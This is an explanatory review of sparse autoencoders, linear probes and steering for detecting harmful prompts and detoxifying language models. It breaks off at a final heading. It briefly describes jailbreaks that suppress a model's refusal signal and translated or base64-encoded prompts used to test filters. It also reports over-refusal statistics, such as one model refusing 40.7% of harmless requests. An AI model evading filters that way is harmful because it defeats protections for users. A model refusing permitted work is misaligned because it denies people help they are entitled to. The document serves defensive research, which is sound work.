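# Disentangled concept representations for safety classifiers and detoxification of language models

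## How language models hold concepts and how they are made safer

A language model is a program that continues text, and it computes each continuation using long lists of numbers. One list usually encodes many concepts, such as a sentence's subject, its language, its tone, and whether it asks for something dangerous. A disentangled representation describes those numbers using separate parts for separate concepts, so that an engineer can read or change one concept without changing the others. Safety researchers use these representations to detect harmful text, make a model's output less toxic, or strengthen its refusals.

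Researchers try to disentangle concepts because a tool aimed at one concept often affects related ones. A filter for abuse may block a medical text, and an edit that suppresses abuse may make the model worse at writing about medicine. Most attempts to prevent this rely on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of concepts from the model's internal numbers. Much simpler alternatives include training a classifier directly on those numbers, giving the model a written instruction, and training it further on examples of good answers. Researchers disagree about whether the dictionary is worth the extra effort, and some doubt that models need disentangling at all.

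### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a residual stream: at any depth it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer adds twice. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is there. If x_ℓ enters layer ℓ, and the two modules produce the vectors a_ℓ and m_ℓ, then

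x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + a_ℓ + m_ℓ.

After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which is few for the amount of information it carries. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for concepts as directions in the stream, which may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes.

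### Concepts as directions, and superposition

The idea that concepts lie along directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each w is the direction of one concept and each f is how strongly that concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis is only an approximation. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, some interpretable concepts have a more complicated geometry than one straight line.

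A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of human text presumably needs far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

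Overlapping directions cause fewer errors when features are rarely active. An active feature looks like a faint activation of every feature whose direction it overlaps, an effect known as interference. If most features are absent most of the time, few of them interfere at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint activations. High-dimensional spaces also help, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Shi and colleagues quote a formula that gives a lower bound on the largest overlap. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, realistic sizes for a current model and its dictionary, this bound is only about 0.015, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Lack of space alone therefore does not force large overlaps between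 particular concepts. Where large overlaps occur, the more likely cause is that the two concepts appear in the same texts or call for similar continuations.

Representations are entangled when reading or changing one concept also picks up or changes another, and disentangled when it does not. A single unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) treat monosemanticity as a local and stricter form of disentanglement and introduce a score for it. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, but that alone does not prove that the underlying concept directions overlap. For example, if two perpendicular concept directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but rotating the space back separates the concepts perfectly.

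### A worked example with two directions

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, with directions a = (1, 0) for "insult" and b = (0.6, 0.8) for "anatomy". Both have length 1, and their overlap, the dot product a·b, is 0.6. If a medical text contains no insult and two units of anatomy, its activation is x = 2b = (1.2, 1.6).

An insult detector that measures x along a and raises an alarm above 1 gets 1.2, a false alarm caused entirely by overlap. Shi and colleagues write any such reading as signal plus cross-talk (plus noise). Here the signal is 0 because there is no insult, and the cross-talk is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

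Correction has the same problem. Removing the insult component means subtracting 1.2a, which leaves (0, 1.6). This lowers the value along b from 2 to 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, so an operation aimed at insults has removed 36% of the anatomy signal from a text that contains no insult. Decomposing x with a dictionary that contains both directions gives coefficients of 0 for insult and 2 for anatomy, so the detector does not flag the text and there is nothing to remove.

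The example slightly overstates the dictionary's advantage, because with two concepts in two dimensions a well-trained linear classifier can also avoid the false alarm. Instead of measuring along a, it can measure along v = (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for a pure unit of insult and 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for a pure unit of anatomy. Ordinary training could find that direction if the training set contained enough harmless medical texts.

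If we add a third concept, "hospital", as c = (0, 1), no direction in the plane can respond to insult and ignore both of the others. A dictionary can still code the medical text as 2b by choosing the explanation with the fewest active concepts. But 1.2a + 1.6c gives the same activation, (1.2, 1.6), so the dictionary would also code a text with real insults set in a hospital as harmless anatomy. Sparse methods assume that concepts rarely occur together, and they fail when that assumption is false.

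### Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering

In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large collection of activations, without labels. Let x be an activation, and let f be a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary. The SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

and training adjusts the two matrices W and the two offsets b to make the reconstruction loss small, for instance in the normalized form that Härle and colleagues use:

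L = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖².

The first line is the encoder with its sparse activation σ, and the second is the decoder. Common choices for σ are the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the top-k rule, which keeps only the k largest entries. With a ReLU, training usually adds a penalty on the total strength of the features, because otherwise most of them could stay active. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary. A feature is one of these columns and its strength in f, and ablating the feature means setting that strength to zero. None of these steps changes the language model itself.

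For the medical text, an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns (1.2, 1.6) into f = (0, 2). A decoder with the columns a and b turns this back into (1.2, 1.6), so the loss is zero. Real SAEs are far larger. Alibaba's Qwen Team released SAEs for seven of its own models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The SAEs for a model with 4,096 dimensions have about 64,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token.

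Researchers must then work out what the features mean. One approach runs two sets of texts through the SAE, one with the concept and one without, and picks the features whose average strength differs most between them. Another collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly and has a language model describe what they share. Neither approach guarantees that the concept has its own feature, because the SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations. Härle and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on identical data at the same layer still learn different features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, so tests on an actual safety task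 count for more.

A probe skips the dictionary. It is a classifier, usually linear, trained on activations with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless":

p = sigmoid(w·x + b).

The sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training sets w and b so that p is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. Researchers commonly report the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. Another variant takes even less compute because it has no training loop. It uses the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts as its direction.

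A weak probe can miss a concept that is present. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, however often the features occur. A pair of ReLUs, one for each sign, recovers 99% if each feature is independently present 1% of the time, and errs only when both are present. A strong probe can also mislead, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Testing whether it does requires changing the activation and observing the output.

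Steering does this with the rule

h′ = h + αd,

where h is an activation, d a direction and α a strength. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it, while the weights stay as they were. In SAE steering d is a column of the decoder. The Qwen Team give the case of a model that received an English prompt and slipped into Chinese halfway through its answer. They found a strongly active feature for Chinese, suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. It is one hand-picked case, but it shows the procedure.

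In dense steering, the direction d is computed from raw activations. The usual method, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces through the earlier literature, takes the difference in activations between opposing prompts and averages it over many pairs. Steering this way requires no retraining, but it can damage fluency or reasoning. The same direction can also be used to detect a concept, as in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which uses one difference of averages both as a harmfulness score and as a steering vector.

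Steering with a clean direction can still do damage, because it applies the same push to every text. Even if a is exactly the right direction for insult, steering the medical text with d = a and α = −1 moves it to (0.2, 1.6) and lowers its reading along b from 2 to 1.4. Ablating the insult feature would have left this text unchanged, because the feature's strength was already zero. The harm a method does to unrelated texts therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the dictionary to decide when to intervene or only to choose a direction.

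### Fine-tuning, prompting and guardrails

Most established methods for making a model safer change its weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers. To teach refusals, the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals, and usually also pair harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Training raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the tokens before it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 (the shorter dimension of B and A), this means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

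Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs: for the same prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It minimizes

L = −log sigmoid(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before, and β sets how much a given shift counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the frozen copy. For detoxification the pairs consist of a clean and a toxic continuation.

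Prompting adds an instruction before the user's text without changing the model's weights. A guardrail is a separate classifier, often itself a language model such as Meta's Llama Guard, that screens the model's inputs or outputs. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared SAE steering with DPO, SFT through LoRA, prompting and other methods. They argue against weight training because preference data are expensive and because the result is hard to interpret and often amounts to a shortcut that a clever prompt can get around.

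Measurements inside models give the last point some support. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using what each module adds to the residual stream. They also measured how far each addition shifts the model's next-token scores from words of compliance towards words of refusal. The probes could already distinguish the prompts before post-training, and they did not systematically improve afterwards. But the MLPs' shift towards refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, grew in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median 23% of the positive part of that relative shift before post-training and 64% after. Post-training therefore seems mostly to have linked refusal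 to a distinction the network could already make. Because post-training combines several procedures, the result cannot be attributed to SFT or DPO specifically.

### Toxic wording, harmful content and refusal

Toxicity, harmfulness and refusal are different things, though papers on safer models often treat "toxic", "harmful" and "refused" as near-synonyms. Toxicity is a matter of wording, such as insults, slurs and threats, while harmfulness depends on what a text enables people to do. Polite instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful but contain no toxic words, and a quarrel in a novel may contain dozens of toxic words without hurting anyone. Refusal is a model's behavior, and it can be right or wrong. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

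Models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. Activations at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, clustered by whether the model would refuse. Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, which on its own would suggest that the two are the same.

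The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between a harm direction and a refusal direction in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which makes the two directions close to perpendicular.

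The distinction matters for detection because some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. A detector built on the refusal direction would miss them, so Zhao and colleagues built one on harmfulness instead. In the model Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guardrail Llama Guard 3. Persuasion was one of its best cases. Across jailbreak methods, the researchers describe it as comparable to Llama Guard 3 and in some cases better.

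A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer, so counting refusals cannot replace measuring harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found practically no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones.

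A harmless answer is not necessarily a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a check of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had deflected on grounds of language or failed to produce a usable answer. A model can therefore look safe because it is too weak to answer well, or because a clumsy intervention has damaged its ability to do so.

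A blanket refusal can also hide abilities that a researcher wants to test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) measures separately whether a model produces harmful content, refuses, detects harm and explains it. Some of the altered models refused even to say whether a request was harmful, so the researchers had to write the opening of the answer to see whether these models could still detect harm.

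### RealToxicityPrompts and automatic scorers

RealToxicityPrompts, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), is the standard test for toxic wording. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, then cut every sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt that a model has to continue. Roughly 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic, meaning they score at least 0.5.

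Because a model can continue the same prompt in different ways, Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.75 and 88% on toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 48% on non-toxic ones. These worst-case figures can be high even when toxic continuations are rare. For example, if each continuation of a prompt had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, about 48% of sets of 25 would include at least one toxic continuation.

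The same paper tested several remedies on GPT-2. Banning a list of swearwords lowered the 48% only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the activations during generation, lowered it to 17%. However, the PPLM figure is based on only 10 continuations per prompt, and sampling fewer continuations by itself lowers a worst-case measure. PPLM also took 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

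All these numbers depend on the scorer, Perspective, which defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues found that its labels matched human judgments on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2, so it was less reliable on the kind of text the benchmark uses it to score.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and lists many failures. The tool scores text without context, so it flags people who quote hate speech to oppose it, and it penalizes slurs that a group has reclaimed. It overrates the toxicity of African-American English and misses hate that contains no hateful word. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. As in the two-direction example, this false alarm occurs because identity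 words overlap with abuse in the training data and the score picks up both. The tool is also used to measure progress in detoxification, so a method can lower the score by steering a model away from mentioning gay people at all.

Scores for the same text have also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, and it did not announce every update. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are not comparable unless someone has rescored the texts. Researchers also disagree about what a single score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that the text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text.

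Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can use it to rescore text. Many researchers already use Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, but according to its documentation, it counts profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Goyal and colleagues take 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generate one continuation for each without random sampling, and average the Detoxify scores. This average will normally be far lower than one based on the highest score among 25 continuations, so two papers may report toxicities of 0.2 and 0.5 for the same model. Neither Perspective nor Detoxify checks whether the text makes sense, so a model that steering has reduced to gibberish can score close to zero.

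## Classifying dangerous prompts from features or from raw activations

Perspective and Detoxify score text that already exists. A classifier that uses a model's activations can classify a request before the model answers it, and it adds little computation because the model computes those activations anyway. Its input can be either raw activations or SAE features. Disentangling should help, because a detector that can weigh "pathogen" separately from "biology homework" is less likely to confuse the two.

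### Anthropic's test with bioweapon prompts

In 2024 Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, compared the two inputs on prompts related to bioweapons, some harmful and some harmless. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they offered the results as preliminary. Both of their classifiers were ordinary probes, trained by logistic regression: one read the raw activation x and the other the feature list f, taken in both cases from the middle layer of the model. They also differed in the penalty that training added to keep the weights small:

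for features, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

for raw activations, λ(w₁² + w₂² + …).

Penalizing the absolute values of the weights drives most of them to exactly zero, so the feature classifier relies on a few features that a person can look up one by one. Penalizing the squares of the weights shrinks them all but sets almost none to zero, which suits raw activations because their coordinates have no meaning on their own.

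The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on five synthetic sets and one human-written set. They also trained the SAE on far more biology text than a general sample would contain, so that its dictionary would have finer-grained biological entries. The feature classifier therefore benefited from a large amount of unlabelled biology text that the raw-activation classifier did not have, which matters when comparing the two.

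The model produces a list of numbers for each token in a prompt, but a classifier needs one list for the whole prompt. The researchers tried using only the last token's list, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens. They also tried taking the maximum of each number across the prompt. For a feature, this maximum has a clear meaning because it shows whether the concept came up anywhere in the prompt and how strongly.

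Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over a text can destroy information. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the directions are the ones used earlier, a = (1, 0) for insult and b = (0.6, 0.8) for anatomy. One token is an insult with the activation (1, 0), and the other is an anatomical term with the activation 2b = (1.2, 1.6). The maximum of each feature over the text is 1 for insult and 2 for anatomy, which is correct. The maximum of each coordinate gives (1.2, 1.6), the same as the anatomical term alone, so a classifier that sees only these maximums cannot detect the insult. A raw-activation classifier can avoid this by scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score. With the weights v = (1, −0.75), the insult scores 1 and the anatomical term scores 0, so the classifier still detects the insult. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of the activations instead of the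 token scores, which gives features an advantage that does not come entirely from disentangling.

The first experiment used a small model with 18 layers. On the synthetic sets, classifiers that used each feature's maximum activation across the prompt did as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better. On the human-written set, using the last token worked better than taking the maximum. The second experiment used Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time, and a sparse autoencoder with a million features. Maximum feature activations again did best on the synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on the human-written ones.

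The human-written set deserves the most weight because a deployed filter receives prompts that people write. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why the ranking changed on this set. They suspected that taking each feature's maximum over the prompt lets the classifier overfit, since about 100 times as many features are active somewhere in a prompt as at its last token. With so many features, a classifier can easily learn patterns that come from the generator of the synthetic prompts rather than from bioweapons content.

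Features did clearly better than raw activations when the format of the prompts changed. The researchers translated one of the synthetic sets into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, against 0.90 for raw activations, so it misranked about 4% of the pairs of harmful and harmless prompts instead of 10%. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one case, rewriting a question about recovering from pneumonia in text-message spelling changed the raw-activation classifier's result, while the feature classifier classified both versions as harmless.

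That is the best evidence in the study for disentangling, but it came from a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology. A general-purpose dictionary might not have done as well. Oversampling biology improved the feature classifier on every test set except the human-written one. The texts used to train the language model, the SAE and the classifier must also be consistent about labels that mark which speaker is the human and which the assistant. If some include the labels and others omit them, performance drops.

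Features also had an advantage in decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no questions. With up to five questions in a row, trees on features did better than trees on raw activations, though both did worse than logistic regression. A tree with at most two questions in a row used three features, each of which fired on a recognizable topic related to dangerous pathogens. A reviewer can check such a tree by reading it, but can't check thousands of weights on raw activations that way. Bricken and colleagues still called raw activations a strong baseline and suggested that they may be preferable where accuracy matters more than the specific benefits of features.

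### A misleading cue in the training data

Because the weights were readable, the researchers could find a problem that accuracy scores would not have revealed. One of the features with the largest weights counted strongly towards "harmless" but fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as the length of a paper or the style of its headings. Such instructions have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

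The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and a large majority of the prompts where it was active were harmless. The classifier had learned a correlation that was real in this data but useless for recognizing bioweapons. The researchers then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets and stayed the same on the human-written one. The synthetic test sets therefore had the same defect as the training set, and if Bricken and colleagues had tested only on synthetic prompts, a classifier that relied on formatting would have looked better than one that did not.

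Academic formatting led both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier to judge harmful prompts harmless. Using features did not prevent this because the problem was in the data. But the features helped identify the problem, which made it possible to fix the data, for instance by adding harmful prompts with the same formatting.

### The information left over by the dictionary

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. The reconstruction error, or residual, is the difference r = x − x̂ between the true activation x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂. (It is unrelated to the residual stream.) Where features did worse than raw activations, Bricken and colleagues trained a separate logistic classifier on r and added its predicted probability to the features as one more input, which closed the gap.

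A classifier using only the residual did about as well as one using the features or the raw activations. If the dictionary's features had captured everything relevant to bioweapons, the residual should have been nearly useless.

The researchers proposed an explanation, which they did not test. The penalty on feature strength that they used in training their SAE makes every feature come out slightly too weak. Suppose a concept with a direction d of length 1 is present with strength s. The SAE picks the strength f that minimizes

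(s − f)² + λf.

Setting the derivative −2(s − f) + λ to zero gives f = s − λ/2. With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the feature has strength 1.8, and 0.2d stays behind in the residual. If several concepts with perpendicular directions are active, the residual is

r = (λ/2)(d₁ + d₂ + …),

a faint copy of the list of active concepts. Faintness does not trouble a logistic classifier much, because it can use larger weights.

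On this account, the dictionary found the right concepts and the residual only repeats them. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack entries for part of what separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the residual may hold the missing part. Repeating the test on a top-k SAE, which needs no penalty on strength, would help decide between the two explanations. So would training a probe only on the reconstruction x̂. If that probe did as well as one trained on x, the dictionary would have lost nothing needed for the task.

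### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran that second test, among others, and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially prompts that differ from the training examples, where Anthropic's features had done best.

A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature failed to fit even the training examples, so no single feature represented harmful intent. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse than the raw-activation probe on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of this gap. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ also generalized worse than one on the raw activations x,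 which indicates that the SAE had discarded information about intent. Shrinkage alone cannot easily explain this result, because if the SAE weakens all features uniformly, a probe can compensate by raising its weights.

The two companies' results seem to conflict, but differences between their experiments could explain why. Anthropic's classifier could use as many features as its penalty allowed and took each feature's maximum over the prompt, whereas DeepMind's sparse probes used only a few features. Bioweapons also have their own vocabulary, and a dictionary trained on a lot of biology text probably has features for it. Harmful intent can involve any topic, so it may be too broad for any set of 20 features to describe. Both teams found that a dictionary works better when its training text resembles the text it will be used on.

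Like Anthropic's team before it, DeepMind's team found SAEs fairly helpful for spotting defects in datasets, but it gave SAE research a lower priority from then on. By December 2025 this change had become a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving concrete safety problems and measuring progress on them. Under that policy, an SAE is worth using only if it beats a probe at some task.

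### Sparse probing on many datasets

A single task can favour either method by chance, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained on raw activations across 113 datasets, most of them unrelated to safety. It tested four conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful concepts ought to help: very few labelled examples, highly imbalanced classes, wrong labels in the training data, and test data that differ from the training data. With few examples, for instance, many directions in a raw activation separate the classes by chance, and a probe restricted to meaningful features should be less likely to pick one that fails on new data.

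The evaluation tested whether SAE probes would help an engineer who already has a set of standard methods for raw activations, such as logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, the engineer picks the method that does best on held-out validation data. If features capture something the other methods miss, adding SAE probes to the set should improve the engineer's test results. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve test results in any of the four conditions.

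Averaging over many datasets can hide differences, because some tasks leave almost no room for improvement. On one task, every score in a row of the detailed results is 0.991 or higher, while on another the scores range from 0.551 to 0.856. The engineer's test is less affected by this than a plain average, since a dataset on which every method succeeds favors neither method. But it cannot rule out that features help with a kind of task the collection barely covers, such as Anthropic's encoded prompts.

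Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined the two advantages that Bricken and colleagues had reported. Features did look better than raw activations when a classifier could combine information from all tokens. But this advantage mostly disappeared once the raw-activation probe could do the same through attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token before adding them up. The example with the insult and the anatomical term also suggests that the original comparison reflected how the classifiers combined tokens as much as whether they used features or raw activations.

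The researchers also used features to find spurious cues and mislabelled examples, but they could find similar problems with simple methods that needed no SAE. A raw-activation probe has no readable weights, but a person can sort the training examples by its score and read the ones at the extremes. An SAE may still make the search more convenient by providing a description of what the suspicious examples share.

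### The same request in a different setting

A safety filter has to recognize a request whatever surrounds it. The encoded prompts were one test of this, and Mei and Ma's *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) tests it systematically for features. Mei and Ma altered each of 1,000 harmless English sentences in six ways. Four alterations changed the context by adding an unrelated sentence in front, a competing task, an instruction about how to respond, or a format such as a labelled field. The other two were small edits to punctuation or a minor word. They ran the texts through 27 SAEs from eight models and always compared the features at the same word.

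After an unrelated sentence was added in front, 46% of the features active at the word were new, and 47% of those active before were no longer active. Only 38% of the features active in either version were active in both. This overlap was much higher after small edits, at 69% for punctuation changes and 78% for word substitutions.

Part of this effect comes from the model, because attention lets the surrounding text change the activation before it reaches the SAE. In Pythia, one of the smaller models, blocking attention to the inserted text cut the features' response to an unrelated sentence to 5.5% of its original size. An SAE whose features did not reflect these changes could not reconstruct the activation.

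The changes matter for a filter only if they affect its decision. Mei and Ma trained probes on SAE features with 1,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. One probe used features from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the other used features from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They set each alarm threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms on the harmless validation prompts, then froze everything and altered the test prompts.

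| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a nonzero weight | 415 | 862 |
| AUROC, unaltered prompts | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Harmful prompts missed, unaltered | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmless prompts flagged, unaltered | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| AUROC, altered prompts | 0.926–0.938 | 0.906–0.923 |
| Decisions that changed | 4.2–8.0% | 5.5–9.5% |

Up to one decision in ten changed, even though the AUROC hardly moved. This is possible because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If an alteration adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but every prompt that was less than 0.5 below the threshold is now flagged as harmful. Something similar happened in Gemma, where new settings pushed the scores of both harmless and harmful prompts towards "harmful" compared with the small edits. A team that reports only AUROC on altered prompts would miss this shift.

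Because the probe is linear, the change in its score is exactly the sum of the contributions of its features. If δ_f is the change in feature f, rescaled as the probe requires, and w_f its weight, then

z(altered) − z(original) = Σ w_f δ_f.

How much a feature changes a probe's score depends on how much its activation changes as well as on its weight, so a feature with a modest weight can still flip the decision. Mei and Ma's redistribution sensitivity score therefore compares a prompt with five altered versions of it. It keeps the features that respond in at least four of the versions, nearly always in the same direction, and selects up to 20 with the largest average change. These features contributed about twice as much to changes in the probe's score as the features with the largest weights did (0.240 against 0.110 for Gemma, and 0.370 against 0.188 for Llama). Bricken and colleagues found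 the formatting cue by reading down the list of the largest weights. That method can uncover what a classifier learned from its training data, but it will miss many of the features that make its decisions unstable on new prompts.

Restoring the selected features to their original values, inside the probe only, reversed about 72% of the errors that the alterations had caused. Mei and Ma also ranked prompts by how close these features had brought the probe to a wrong decision. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have caught 89% of the errors for Gemma and 93% for Llama. Because the ranking uses each prompt's true label, it can help audit a filter on labelled prompts but cannot warn of errors in live traffic.

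The main experiments show that features shift considerably with the setting and that a few of them account for most of the resulting errors. They include no probe on raw activations, so they don't show whether such a probe would have kept more of its decisions. DeepMind's results suggest that it might have. The study's strongest argument for features is therefore that they help engineers diagnose errors. The same sum is just as exact on raw coordinates, but its terms have no meaning that an engineer could act on.

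### Probes in production at Google and Anthropic

Both companies that ran the early comparisons went on to use raw activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the probes used with Gemini, Google's main model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes trained on short prompts lost accuracy on very long ones, because averaging over tens of thousands of tokens drowned out a short dangerous passage. One of the new designs computes several scores for each token and keeps the maximum of each score across the prompt, so a long harmless stretch cannot dilute a dangerous one. Anthropic's 2024 experiment also took the maximum across tokens, but of coordinates instead of scores.

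Google's researchers got the best balance of accuracy and compute by pairing a probe with a language model prompted to judge requests. The probe screens every request, and the language model sees only those the probe is unsure about. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar cascade, which combines linear probes on Claude's activations with separate classifier models. Anthropic reports that this cascade refuses 0.05% of production traffic and uses one fortieth of the compute needed by a classifier that reads every exchange in full.

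None of these probes uses a dictionary or tries to separate concepts beyond the one it detects. They are robust because they were trained on varied data and combine tokens better. The early feature classifiers had also been strongest in these two areas. Feature classifiers are still used elsewhere, for example in the Qwen Team's work on toxicity, and some researchers detect harmful prompts from a few individual neurons.

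### Asking the model itself

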